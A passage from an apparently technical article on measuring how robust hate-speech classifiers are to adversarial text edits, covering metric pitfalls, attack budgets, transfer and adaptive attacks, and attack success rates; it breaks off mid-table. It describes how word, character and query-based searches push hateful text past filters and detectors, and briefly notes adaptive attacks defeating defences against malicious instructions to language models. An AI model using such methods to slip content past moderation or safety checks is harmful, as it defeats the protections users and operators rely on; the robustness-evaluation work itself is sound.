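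At a manipulated share of 50%, SWE2's hate recall works out to about 0.81 (range 0.80 to 0.83), using the accuracy of 0.966 from the ablation table. The paper reports 0.967 elsewhere, but with that value the equations give 368 missed tweets and only 331 errors in total. So 0.967 can be right only if the unrounded accuracy is at the very edge of the range that rounds to it.

The paper also reports SWE2's detection rates for hateful tweets with no listed hate word, with one, and with several, which allows a rough check of the reconstructed recall of 0.87. Averaging these rates, weighted by group size, gives an overall recall of 0.91. A higher figure would make sense if the rates cover the whole collection, because they would then include the tweets that SWE2 was trained on.

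### A baseline that flags too much

On clean tweets, Zhang'18 detected 94% of the hateful ones and SWE2 detected 87%. Zhang'18 still leads after allowing for rounding, with recall of at least 0.92 against at most 0.90 for SWE2. SWE2 has better accuracy and a better F1 score in both classes because it raised about 40 false alarms, while Zhang'18 raised more than 300. Which classifier a moderator would prefer depends on how they weigh a missed hateful post against a wrongly removed one, and the published scores don't cover that choice.

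Under full manipulation the contrast is much sharper, with false alarms making up about 97% of the baseline's errors. The baseline flagged nearly one in five legitimate tweets after a typo. On these figures, hardly any hateful tweets evaded it, although Mou and colleagues present the fall from 0.957 to 0.841 as the effect of an attack that imitates people evading detection. A network that had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of hate would behave this way. This would be a serious fault for a website, but the people harmed would be ordinary users who mistype a word, and blocking more messages would make the harm worse.

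There are two reasons to be careful with this reading. The first is that the baseline's scores at 50%, an accuracy of 0.919 and a macro F1 of 0.887, cannot occur together. To get both, the baseline would have had to flag hateful tweets amounting to 19.3% of the test set, but only 16.7% of the tweets were hateful.

Mou and colleagues also ran an additional test in which they altered only hateful tweets. They write that the baseline's performance dropped rapidly there too, but they give no figures. If manipulation raised the baseline's hate recall from 0.94 to 0.97, its accuracy in this test should have risen slightly. The reported drop and the higher recall can both be true only if something else differed between the two tests, such as the trained network or its threshold.

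Fazekas and Kovács stress that a contradiction of the first kind is certain, with no statistical guesswork. It proves that either the scores or the assumed set-up is wrong, but not which. The baseline's columns in the table are therefore less trustworthy than SWE2's, whose figures are at least possible at every published share.

### Two formulas with one name

A different formula for macro F1 might explain the impossible pair. The usual one, used so far, averages the F1 scores of the classes:

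averaged F1 = (F1 (hateful) + F1 (legitimate)) / 2

The other first averages the precision of the two classes, giving P̄, and their recall, giving R̄, and then combines the averages:

F1 of averages = 2P̄R̄ / (P̄ + R̄)

*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. The gap is widest when all the errors go in one direction. In the paper's example, a classifier gets 100 items of each class right and 10,000 wrong in total. If it makes 5,000 errors in each direction, both formulas give about 0.02. If all 10,000 errors go in one direction, averaged F1 is still 0.02, but F1 of averages is 0.505. This is a problem in a robustness test because successful manipulation often pushes the errors in one direction.

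Both formulas are in use. The tutorial *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) teaches the second. Opitz examined 42 papers that describe shared classification tasks and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their measure. One team in such a task learned only after training its system that the organisers were using the other formula for macro F1.

If macro F1 is computed as the F1 of averages (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, each averaged over the classes), the baseline's result at 50% manipulation becomes possible, with a hate recall of about 0.98. Its result at full manipulation would then imply a hate recall of about 0.83 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16. Roughly four fifths of its errors would still be false alarms, so that finding does not depend on the formula.

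The other evidence makes this explanation unlikely. It would mean that the baseline's recall rises from 0.94 on clean tweets to 0.98 at 50% and then falls to 0.83 at 100%, although recall should change linearly with the share of manipulated tweets. SWE2's published F1 of 0.902 at 100% would also be impossible, because the F1 of averages cannot be lower than about 0.908 at an accuracy of 0.951. In the paper's table of clean results, macro F1 is clearly the average of the class scores. An error in the baseline's 50% figures or a difference in the test data seems more likely than a change of formula.

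Curvature does not explain the pair either. Macro F1 need not change linearly with the manipulated share, because the number of flagged messages in the denominator of F1 also changes. For the baseline, however, mixing the two reconstructed confusion matrices in equal parts gives a macro F1 of 0.848, which is slightly below 0.855, the midpoint between its two end values, and well below the published 0.887.

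### Different errors, same macro F1

Macro F1 can stay the same while errors move from one class to the other. When Mou and colleagues tested SWE2 on balanced data and on the full data, which has five legitimate tweets per hateful one, the hateful class's F1 score was 0.953 on the balanced data and 0.921 on the full data, while the legitimate class's rose from 0.953 to 0.985. Macro F1 therefore did not change, which they took as a sign of robustness. By the same reconstruction, SWE2 missed about 5% of hateful tweets in the balanced data and 13% in the full data, while its false-alarm rate fell from about 5% to 0.5%.

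Accuracy and macro F1 can also hide the effect of an attack. The invented classifier detects 80 of 100 hateful messages and flags 45 of 900 legitimate ones. Suppose that misspellings lower the scores of all messages, so that it detects only 60 hateful messages and flags 11 legitimate ones.

| | Hateful missed | Legitimate flagged | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 20 | 45 | 0.935 | 0.837 |
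| Manipulated | 40 | 11 | 0.949 | 0.837 |

The classifier now misses twice as much hate speech, yet macro F1 is unchanged and accuracy has risen. A tester who published only those two scores would conclude that the manipulation did no harm.

### The most that accuracy can lose

When the tester alters only hateful messages, accuracy cannot fall by more than their share of the test set, and the exact ceiling is lower still. The worst that can happen is that every altered message that the classifier used to detect becomes a miss. If the tester picks a share r of the hateful messages at random, then on average

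loss of accuracy ≤ r × π × hate recall on clean messages

SWE2's accuracy can fall by at most 7.3 points when half of the hateful tweets are altered and 14.6 points when all of them are. An attack that got every hateful tweet past SWE2 would leave its accuracy at 0.829, close to the 0.833 that a program would score on this test set by labeling everything legitimate. The maximum drop shrinks as hate becomes rarer. If 1% of messages were hateful, the same complete failure would lower accuracy by 0.9 points, and hate is often rarer than that on real platforms.

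SWE2 detected about a sixth fewer hateful tweets under full manipulation than on clean tweets.

Macro F1 does better than accuracy here. Labelling everything legitimate gives an F1 score of 0 for the hateful class and 0.909 for the legitimate class, so macro F1 is 0.455. If SWE2 failed completely, its macro F1 would fall from 0.953 to almost the same score, 0.453. The two measures differ most clearly for the baseline under full manipulation. Its accuracy of 0.841 is less than one point above that of labelling everything legitimate, but its macro F1 is 0.783.

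A test on hateful messages alone can also make a classifier look robust when it merely flags anything misspelled. This may have happened in the later study by Mou and Lee. Their most robust baseline, the model by Waseem and Hovy, had a hate recall of 0.785 on clean messages but scored 0.874 on hateful messages with character changes. If that score is recall, as seems likely, the model caught a larger share of the altered hateful messages than of the clean ones. The 1,000 altered messages may have been easier to classify, or the misspellings may have made the model more likely to predict hate.

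### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews coefficient

Other summary measures are meant for classes of unequal size. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of hate recall and the share of legitimate messages that the classifier passes. The *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC, is the correlation between the decisions and the correct labels. It is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for decisions unrelated to the labels. The two measures rank the classifiers differently when computed from the reconstructed errors.

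| | SWE2, clean | SWE2, 100% | Zhang'18, clean | Zhang'18, 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.935 | 0.863 | 0.949 | 0.893 |
| MCC | 0.908 | 0.815 | 0.855 | 0.631 |

(These values are calculations from the reconstructed errors, so the doubts about the baseline's figures apply here too.)

The baseline scores higher on balanced accuracy both times, while SWE2 scores higher on MCC. Balanced accuracy gives one percentage point of hate recall the same weight as one percentage point of false alarms, although a point of false alarms here involves five times as many tweets. MCC also depends on how many flags are correct, and under full manipulation about half of the tweets the baseline flagged were legitimate.

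Balanced accuracy corrects the main fault of accuracy, because a classifier that labels everything legitimate scores exactly 0.5, however rare hate is. Opitz shows that balanced accuracy equals the accuracy one would get after making the classes equally large. It also changes linearly with the manipulated share, provided that the share is the same in both classes. But it doesn't show which class lost recall. SWE2 lost 14 points of hate recall and its balanced accuracy fell by 7, and a 14-point rise in false alarms would have lowered it by the same amount.

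*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends MCC over accuracy and F1 because MCC is high only if the classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for medical imaging, adds that MCC stays the same if the positive and negative classes are swapped, unlike the F1 score of one class.

But MCC depends on the class mixture. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive a formula that makes this visible. With f for the false-alarm rate and β for the share of messages that the classifier flags:

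MCC = √(π(1 − π) / (β(1 − β))) × (h − f)

Only the first factor changes with the test set, since the second describes the classifier alone. In a calculation by Baygin and colleagues, a classifier with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 has an MCC of 0.704 when half of the cases are positive and 0.074 when one in a thousand is, while its balanced accuracy stays at 0.85. If the classifier flags nothing, β is 0 and MCC is undefined, although the widely used software library scikit-learn returns 0.

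Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, argues that a high MCC does not guarantee good performance. If the reference labels contain errors, even a classifier no better than a coin toss can appear to have a high MCC. This matters for manipulated messages because they usually keep the labels that people gave to the originals.

Chicco and colleagues, who favour MCC, concede that no single score can be as informative as the confusion matrix. Recall, the false-alarm rate and prevalence are separate quantities, and combining them into one number always loses information.

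### Measures without a threshold

The disagreement over SWE2 and the baseline may be partly due to thresholds. The baseline flags more messages in every class, and a higher threshold might have made it behave more like SWE2. Baygin and colleagues show that five reasonable rules for choosing the threshold gave recalls between 0.78 and 0.95 from the same scores.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful message scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting half. It does not depend on the threshold or on the share of hateful messages, so it is useful for comparing how well two classifiers separate the classes.

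A filter in use has a threshold, however, and an attack can push hateful messages below it without changing the AUC. Suppose three hateful messages score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, three legitimate ones score 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, and the threshold is 0.8. The AUC is 1 and the filter catches all three hateful messages. Now a misspelling in each message halves its score. Every hateful message still scores higher than every legitimate one, so the AUC remains 1, but the highest score is now 0.475, so the filter catches nothing.

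The AUC is also hard to interpret on a mixture of clean and manipulated messages, because it compares messages in pairs and some pairs contain one of each. If the tester manipulates each message independently with probability r, both messages in a pair are manipulated with probability r² and exactly one with probability 2r(1 − r). The expected AUC can therefore change nonlinearly with r even though the attack on each message stays the same.

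Average precision, a related measure, summarises the share of flagged messages that are hateful as the threshold moves. Unlike the AUC, it depends on class sizes. In another example by Baygin and colleagues, reducing the positive cases from half of the test set to 1% lowered average precision from 0.884 to 0.354, while the AUC stayed at 0.866.

### Two small confusion matrices

The simplest remedy is to publish the errors themselves, separately for clean and manipulated messages. The tester runs the classifier on every test message twice, once as collected and once after manipulation, with the same threshold. For the invented classifier and the attack described earlier, which cut its hate recall from 0.80 to 0.40, the result is:

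| | Flagged as hateful | Passed as legitimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean, hateful | 80 | 20 |
| Clean, legitimate | 45 | 855 |
| Manipulated, hateful | 40 | 60 |
| Manipulated, legitimate | 63 | 837 |

These eight counts take up less space than a graph of results at eleven manipulated shares and contain more information. A reader can use them to calculate every measure in this section, including macro F1 by either formula, except the AUC and average precision, which require the classifier's scores. The manipulated share can differ between the classes. For example, if people manipulate 30% of hateful messages and no legitimate ones, hate recall is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.68, the false-alarm rate stays at 0.05, and accuracy is 0.923.

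The table shows only the net loss of 40 detections. A file with the classifier's decisions on each message before and after the attack would also show that 44 detections became misses and 4 misses became detections.

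## The attack budget: edits, similarity, queries and knowledge

The counts for manipulated messages depend on how hard the tester attacked each one. The manipulated share r is only the proportion of messages attacked. Even when r is 100%, one attack may change a single letter in each message and another may replace half the words. The limits on each attack make up the *attack budget*, which covers edits, similarity, queries and knowledge.

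| Limit | Usual unit | What a looser limit gives the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | Characters or words changed per message | More places to alter |
| Similarity | Lowest permitted similarity score | More substitutes for each word |
| Queries | Versions submitted to the classifier per message | More attempts |
| Knowledge | Nothing, the label, the score or the internals | A better idea of what to alter |

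Loosening the limits on a perfect attacker can never improve the classifier's result, because the attacker can still do everything it could before. Real attack programs are less predictable, and one that receives only the classifier's labels can outperform one that receives its scores if it is allowed to change more words.

### Edits per message

Testers count edits either as a plain number or as a share of the message. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of changed words by the total number of words, so three changed words out of 20 give 0.15.

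The choice matters when texts differ in length. Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues, in *Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection*, attacked eight kinds of detector by replacing words with synonyms. Against the most vulnerable one, a small neural network called a GRU, the attack succeeded on 88% of Instagram sessions (a post with its comments) and 87% of tweets. It made an average of 14 changes per session and 6 per tweet, but sessions average 590 words and tweets 13. If the published averages count words, the attack changed about 2% of a session and nearly half of a tweet to reach almost the same success rate.

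The random-noise test in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* measures edits as a share of characters. It covers several levels, so its results form a short curve. These are the F1 scores, in percent, after random deletion of characters:

| Characters deleted | Plain RoBERTa | RoBERTa-OTA | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 97.5 | 98.5 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 92.6 | 94.2 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 85.5 | 88.7 | 3.2 |
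| 15% | 76.2 | 79.6 | 3.5 |

Plain RoBERTa loses 4.9 points in the first step, 7.1 in the second and 9.3 in the third. A tester who stopped at 5% would have seen little difference between the models beyond the gap that already existed on clean text. At 15%, an average-length tweet loses about 22 characters, whereas the SWE2 attack changes one or two letters of a single word.

These scores call for caution for two reasons. First, every tweet in the collection is hateful, and the model only sorts them into five categories, such as religion or gender. An error therefore means that the model chose the wrong category, and a filter that mistook religious hate for ethnic hate would still block it. Second, plain RoBERTa reached 97.5% accuracy on the unaltered 3,000 tweets, compared with 95.0% in cross-validation on the whole collection. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large in a sample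 of this size, so the sample may be unusually easy or include tweets from the model's training data.

The stated level of an attack can also differ from the edits the program made. In the same study, replacing words with slang gave identical scores at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Plain RoBERTa's accuracy under this attack differed from its clean accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, which is one tweet in 3,000. Most likely the program could replace very few words. Testers should therefore report how many edits the program made as well as how many it was allowed.

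### Similarity to the original

Changing "idiots" to "fools" or to "people" counts as one edit, but only "fools" keeps the insult. Many attacks therefore also require a minimum similarity between the new version and the original. This is usually measured as the cosine similarity between the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a network such as the Universal Sentence Encoder produces for the two texts. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and lower values mean they differ more. If the tester lowers the minimum from 0.9 to 0.8, more substitutes qualify for each word and the attack has more chances to succeed. The SWE2 attack has no minimum and picks the least similar misspelling.

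A fixed minimum similarity is stricter for short messages than for long ones. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran TextFooler, which searches for word substitutions, against a BERT model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. In a collection of reviews averaging 20 words, it changed about 3 words per review, and the average similarity was 0.86. In another collection, averaging 215 words, it changed about 10 words per review, and the average similarity was 0.97. (The numbers of changed words are calculated from the published averages.) A minimum of 0.9 would rule out many of the attacks on short reviews but few of those on long ones, even though the attacks on long reviews change about three times as many words. A minimum taken from work on long reviews may therefore be much stricter when applied to tweets.

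### Queries to the classifier

The attacker uses one query each time they submit a version of a message to the classifier and see the result. TextFooler first removes each word in turn to find which ones matter, so it uses about 20 queries on a 20-word message before trying its first synonym. Guo and colleagues measured how often several attacks succeeded on the short film reviews at three query limits.

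| Attack | What the attacker sees | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TextFooler | Scores | 13.7% | 51.9% | 73.2% |
| TextBugger | Scores | 32.6% | 58.9% | 63.3% |
| Five label-only attacks | Final label | 90.7% | 93.6% | 94.6% |

TextFooler succeeds on 14% of the reviews when limited to 50 queries, and on nearly three quarters when allowed 150. A tester who ran only the 50-query attack might call the model robust.

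The label-only attacks succeed far more often at 50 queries even though they receive less information. They replace randomly chosen words until the label changes, then put back as many of the original words as they can. All five start this way, which is why their success rates are the same. At 50 queries they changed between 14% and 31% of the words, compared with 11% for TextFooler, so they needed fewer queries partly because they made more edits. The attacks were tested on sentiment classifiers, and the percentages may not apply to hate speech, but the trade-off between queries and edits exists for any classifier that an attacker can query.

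A query limit also has to suit the length of the text. TextFooler used an average of 110 queries on the 20-word reviews and 733 on the 215-word ones. In *HateBench* (2025), the study that Becker and colleagues repeated, most attacks needed more than 100 queries per message. Juarez and colleagues describe their attacker's queries as limited, but the averages for their word-level attack range from 43 to 10,226, depending on the detector and the platform, so some of their success rates assume an attacker who can send thousands of queries.

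### Knowledge of the classifier

An attacker may know nothing about the classifier, see only its final labels, or see its scores. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's parameters and can calculate how each word affects the result. Tests differ in how they use this knowledge, and some use none.

Random noise needs no knowledge and has no target. A *fixed attack* applies preset alterations without consulting the classifier. *ContiGuard* (2026), for example, describes a test collection built by applying nine preset kinds of alteration to a set of comments. Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and several fine-tuned detectors were scored on this collection. The SWE2 attack is also fixed, although it targets words from a list. A *guided search* tries versions of a message on the tested classifier and uses its outputs to choose the next version, as in the cyberbullying study.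 In a *transfer attack*, the search runs on a different classifier, the surrogate, and the tester then submits the finished messages to the tested classifier.

Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, ran one of the larger transfer tests of the BERT era. Their program looked for the words that most affected the surrogate's score and replaced them with related words until the surrogate no longer labelled the tweet offensive. They tested four main classifiers: Perspective, a combination of neural networks called MIDAS, and two BERT systems called NULI and vradivchev. Each served in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the others. "Accuracy" in their results is the share of offensive tweets that a classifier caught, which makes it a recall figure. On a test set with 240 offensive tweets, NULI's results were:

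| Classifier that guided the attack | Offensive tweets NULI caught |
|---|---:|
| None (clean tweets) | 61% |
| MIDAS | 43% |
| Perspective | 39% |
| vradivchev | 22% |
| NULI itself | Close to 0% |

(The three middle figures subtract the published drops from the clean result.)

NULI's recall under attack ranges from 43% to almost nothing, even though every attack starts from the same tweets and replaces words by the same method. With 240 tweets, chance could explain the difference between 43% and 39%, but not the difference between 43% and 22%. NULI and vradivchev each lost the most recall when the other was the surrogate. Both are fine-tuned versions of BERT, so they probably rely on similar words. A transfer test with a very different surrogate can make a classifier look safer than it would be against an attacker who has access to a similar classifier.

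Rusert and colleagues write in their abstract that such attacks can lower accuracy by more than 50%, which describes their stronger results. Across the four classifiers, the drops ranged from 11 to 46 percentage points on this test set and from 33 to 69 points on a larger one. The largest drop was in vradivchev's recall, which fell from 93% to 24% on the larger set.

Rusert and colleagues also ran fixed attacks that Gröndahl and colleagues had published in 2018, which change the spacing of a tweet or add a misleading word. None of them lowered NULI's recall on offensive tweets. Altered spacing raised it by 6 points, because NULI splits run-together text back into words before classifying it. MIDAS had no such step, and removing all the spaces cut its recall from 66% to zero. NULI would have looked perfectly robust if tested only on the fixed attacks, but a transfer attack could lower its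 recall by 39 points and a direct search could eliminate nearly all of it.

### Attacks designed against a defence

A guided search can still be too weak if the classifier has a defence it was not built to handle. Rusert and colleagues tested VIPER, an attack that replaces letters with look-alike characters at random, and found that it lowered recall by 37 points on average. The average drop shrank to 7 points when they added a step that converts unusual characters back to standard ones. As with the clean-up step in *Baszta*, this result does not show how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about the step and chooses different alterations. To measure that, the tester needs an *adaptive attack*, which is designed against the classifier and its defence together.

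The standard advice on what to assume about an attacker's knowledge comes from research on image classifiers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) told testers to assume that the attacker knows the defence and to design the attack around it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them this way. They found that each defence needed an attack tailored to it, and that running a list of standard attacks was no substitute.

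The problem returned with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks on twelve defences meant to stop malicious instructions to such models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) presents a detector for manipulated text. The detector hides important words one at a time and measures how far the classifier's internal representation of the text moves. In the paper's tests, the representation moved nearly twice as far for manipulated texts as for clean ones. The best version of the detector told the two apart with 76% to 97% accuracy, depending on the attack, the data and the model.

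Tuck and Verma used three standard attacks, which target the text classifier but not the detector. Even so, a detector trained on a character-level attack did much worse on BERT-Attack, which replaces words with ones that fit the context. Its F1 score was 0.943 on the attack it was trained on and 0.649 on BERT-Attack. An adaptive test would search for texts that get past both the classifier and the detector, and its results can't be predicted from the published accuracies.

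### What a failed attack can show

The limits on edits and similarity define a set of permitted versions for each message. The *worst-case hate recall* is the share of hateful messages for which the classifier flags every permitted version. If a single version passes, the message counts as missed. A tester sees only the versions that the attack tried, and therefore

measured recall under attack ≥ worst-case recall

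A successful attack proves that a message can be altered to get past the classifier, but a failed attack doesn't rule this out, because a version the program never tried might still pass.

Suppose an attacker may replace one word in a 20-word message and has 10 substitutes for each word. That gives 200 permitted versions, of which suppose 2 get past the filter. A random replacement then fails 99 times out of 100, so the filter looks almost perfect on this message in a random-noise test, although its worst-case result is a miss. An attacker who keeps trying random versions has a 39% chance of finding one that passes within 50 queries and a 63% chance within 100. An attacker who tries each version once will find one within 199 queries.

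Testing every version soon becomes impractical. There are 19,000 versions with exactly two replaced words and 1.14 million with exactly three. For larger budgets, a worst-case claim needs either a proof that covers all permitted versions or a search strong enough that failing to find a successful attack is meaningful evidence that none exists. Researchers have produced such proofs for some restricted kinds of substitution.

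*Calling the Bluff* reports that TextFooler succeeded on only 6% of attempts against its detector, BRACE, in a test on 500 dialogues. The low rate may reflect a robust detector or a weak attack. The paper gives no query or similarity limits for this result, and Guo and colleagues found that changing only the query limit moved TextFooler's success rate against one model between 14% and 73%. TextFooler was also developed for English, while 47% of the collection from which the 500 dialogues come is Chinese, so it may have found no substitutes for many words. In the same test, deleting 30% of the characters at random lowered BRACE's F1 score from 0.858 to 0.776, so edits can weaken the detector, and a search adapted to Chinese might do more damage than TextFooler did.

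Attacks can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the classifier. Juarez and colleagues note that a word-level attack may fail because the word has no suitable synonym. Their character-level attack, which uses look-alike letters, has no result for an LSTM, another small neural network. Every altered word fell outside the LSTM's vocabulary, so they treat the attack as inapplicable. The blank cells do not mean that the LSTM is immune, since a network that cannot recognise an altered insult may well miss it.

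Juarez and colleagues report maximum success rates of 88% for word-level and 44% for character-level attacks in their abstract, though their results table includes a character-level rate of 49%. The two attacks use different search procedures and make different numbers of changes, so the gap does not prove that detectors handle altered characters better than synonyms. CyberBERT, a fine-tuned language model and one of their strongest detectors on clean text, was the most resistant of the neural networks, with word-level attacks succeeding 10% to 15% of the time. However, it was set to process at most 30 tokens of a text, so the attack had few words to change in an Instagram session of average length.

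A success rate for a well-known attack may come from a much weaker search in one paper than in another. The original BERT-Attack considers up to 48 replacements for each part of a word, which makes more than five million combinations for a word of four parts. Tuck and Verma disclose that they used a lighter version, which swaps whole words, because the full search would have taken too long.

### Two tests labelled "50%"

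Two tests on the same 1,000 messages of 20 words each could both be labeled "50%". Test A misspells one word in half of the messages, as in the SWE2 procedure. Test B alters half of the words in every message.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Messages altered | 500 | 1,000 |
| Words altered in each of them | 1 | 10 |
| Words altered in total | 500 | 10,000 |
| Share of all words | 2.5% | 50% |

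Suppose a classifier's hate recall is 0.80 on clean messages, 0.70 when every message has one altered word and 0.30 when every message has ten. Test A alters one word in half of the hateful messages and gives a recall of 0.75, the average of 0.80 and 0.70. Test B alters ten words in every hateful message and gives 0.30. Someone who found these two results in separate papers, each under the heading "50% manipulation", could easily mistake them for results from a robust classifier and a fragile one.

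Test B is the heavier attack, but more edits do not always do more damage. In *Calling the Bluff*, replacing 50% of the content words with pinyin, the spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, lowered BRACE's F1 score by only 0.001. In the SWE2 test, a manipulated share of 50% lowered the accuracy of Zhang'18 by 3.8 points. About half of the dialogues in BRACE's collection are in English and contain no Chinese to convert, so the true share of altered words was probably far below 50%. BRACE may also cope well with pinyin.

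### Measuring a curve

A result at one budget depends heavily on the limits the tester set. Even the ranking of attacks can change. TextBugger is more effective than TextFooler at 50 queries but less effective at 150. The ranking of classifiers can also change if one resists light attacks well but fails quickly under heavier ones. It is therefore more useful to attack every hateful message and plot hate recall against the budget, changing one limit at a time and stating the others. Results for smaller manipulated shares can be calculated from the clean and fully manipulated results.

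Doing this for queries takes hardly any extra work. The tester runs the search once with a generous limit and records how many queries each success needed. Recall at any lower limit is the share of hateful messages that the classifier caught when clean and that the attack failed to get past it within that many queries. This only works if the search proceeds the same way whatever the limit. PivotAttack's search does not, because the number of words it may change depends on how many queries remain, so the tester has to run it again for each point on the curve.

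The far end of an edit curve shows whether the attack itself works. If the attacker may replace the whole message with no similarity limit, recall should fall to zero, because some harmless sentence will always pass. Carlini and colleagues recommend a check of this kind for image classifiers. If the curve levels off well above zero, the search is failing, and its results at smaller budgets are hard to trust too.

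Reporting recall at a single query limit can hide how much it depends on that limit. The invented classifier from the earlier sections catches 80 of 100 hateful messages when they are clean. If an attack succeeded against those 80 at the rates TextFooler achieved on short film reviews, hate recall would be 0.69 with a limit of 50 queries, 0.38 with 100 and 0.21 with 150.

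## Attack success rate, missed hate and false alarms

The last calculation applied TextFooler's success rates to the 80 hateful messages that the classifier caught when they were clean, but not every published rate can be used this way. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the fraction of attacked messages on which the attack produces the wrong decision. Papers differ on which messages count as attacked and on whether a message that the classifier had already got wrong counts as a success.

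### Four rates for one attack

In the invented test set of 1,000 messages, the classifier originally detected 80 of the 100 hateful messages and missed 20. The earlier attack on all 100 turned 44 of the detections into misses and 4 of the misses into detections, so the classifier missed 60 after the attack.

| Successes | Divided by | ASR |
|---|---|---:|
| 44 new misses | All 1,000 messages | 4.4% |
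| 44 new misses | The 100 altered messages | 44% |
| 60 misses, new and old | The 100 altered messages | 60% |
| 44 new misses | The 80 messages first classified correctly | 55% |

The 4.4% depends mainly on how rare hate is in the test set. The 60% is the miss rate on manipulated hate messages, or 1 minus hate recall. It includes 16 messages that the classifier missed even without manipulation. By that measure, any attack on a classifier that flags nothing has a success rate of 100%. The 55% comes closest to measuring the attack's own effect. Guided searches usually produce this kind of rate because they skip messages that the classifier already gets wrong.

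A tester who attacks both classes also has to choose how to combine their success rates. Chai and colleagues calculate one rate for each class and average the two. In the invented test set, the attack turns 27 of the 855 correctly passed legitimate messages into false alarms, a rate of 3.2%. Averaging this with the 55% for hateful messages gives 29.1%, but pooling the messages from both classes gives 71 of 935, or 7.6%.

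### From success rate to accuracy

The ASR can be converted into accuracy under attack if its denominator is the messages first classified correctly. Suppose there are N test messages and the clean accuracy is A, so the classifier gets N × A of them right. The tester attacks every one of these and leaves the rest alone. The attack succeeds on a fraction ASR of them, which leaves N × A × (1 − ASR) correct decisions. The messages that the classifier got wrong at the start remain errors. Dividing by N gives

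accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

For the invented classifier, this is 0.935 × (1 − 71/935) = 0.864, which matches the direct count. Likewise, hate recall under attack is clean hate recall × (1 − ASR on hateful messages), which here is 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36. If the tester attacks only a random share r of the correctly classified messages, r × ASR replaces ASR in the formula.

The formula gives wrong answers when the ASR is calculated with a different denominator. Using the class-averaged ASR of 29.1%, for example, would put accuracy under attack at 0.663 instead of 0.864. The same problem arises with one defended classifier for which Chai and colleagues report an ASR of 35.2% and an accuracy under attack of 66.5%. These figures would fit the formula only if clean accuracy had been 103%. They are not necessarily wrong, because the ASR gives each class equal weight and the accuracy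 does not.

### When the lower success rate belongs to the worse classifier

The formula also shows why the ASR alone cannot rank classifiers. It measures the loss relative to what the classifier got right at the start, so a weak classifier has less to lose. In this invented example, a tester attacks every correct decision of two classifiers on the same 1,000 messages:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
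|---|---:|---:|
| Correct when clean | 900 | 700 |
| Successful attacks | 360 | 210 |
| ASR | 40% | 30% |
| Correct under attack | 540 | 490 |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.54 | 0.49 |

B has the lower attack success rate, but it also makes more errors under attack. It would need a clean accuracy of at least 0.77 to make as few errors under attack as A.

A may be no easier to attack than B on any given message. Suppose A correctly classifies the same 700 messages as B, plus 200 harder ones whose scores lie close to the threshold. If the attack succeeds on 210 of the 700 for each classifier and on 150 of the extra 200 for A, the results match the table above. The two classifiers are equally robust on the messages they both get right, and A has a higher ASR only because it also classifies the harder messages correctly. A tester can check for this by calculating a second ASR on the messages that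 both classifiers label correctly when clean.

In the extreme case, a classifier catches only the 5 most obvious of 100 hateful messages and still catches all 5 under attack. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 0%, even though it misses 95% of the hateful messages.

Two of the defences for BERT that Chai and colleagues tested rank differently by ASR and by accuracy. The test data was ETHOS, a collection of 998 online comments labelled as hate or not. One defence, FTML, trains the classifier to represent synonyms by similar numbers. The other, LLM-puri, has a language model rewrite each message before BERT classifies it. Under an attack that replaces words with synonyms, FTML had the lower ASR (31.3% against 35.2%), but LLM-puri had the higher accuracy (66.5% against 61.9%).

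Neither number shows how much hate each defence caught. Accuracy and average recall together imply that hate recall under this attack was about 0.52 with FTML and 0.32 with LLM-puri, so the more accurate defence missed far more hate. (This is a calculation from the published figures. It treats the published recall as the average of the two classes and assumes that 43% of the tested messages were hateful, which fits the published precision and F1 well. With 40% or 44%, FTML still comes out ahead.)

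### TaeBench

An attack success rate for hateful messages also leaves out false alarms. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of error on manipulated texts. The version published in April 2025 has the same main results as the one posted in October 2024.

TaeBench is a collection of manipulated toxic texts that a tester can run on any detector without repeating the attacks. "Toxic" here covers harassment, threats and sexual content as well as hate. The starting texts come from two older collections: Jigsaw, which contains comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and a set of tweets compiled by Davidson and colleagues.

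Zhu and colleagues trained three small toxicity classifiers as surrogates and ran 25 attack recipes against them. A recipe combines a type of edit, a search method and limits on the changes. Twenty of the recipes are variants of one attack, ToxicTrap, and the other five adapt existing programs such as TextFooler and TextBugger. Together they produced 936,742 texts, which the researchers filtered in four steps:

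| Step | Texts left |
|---|---:|
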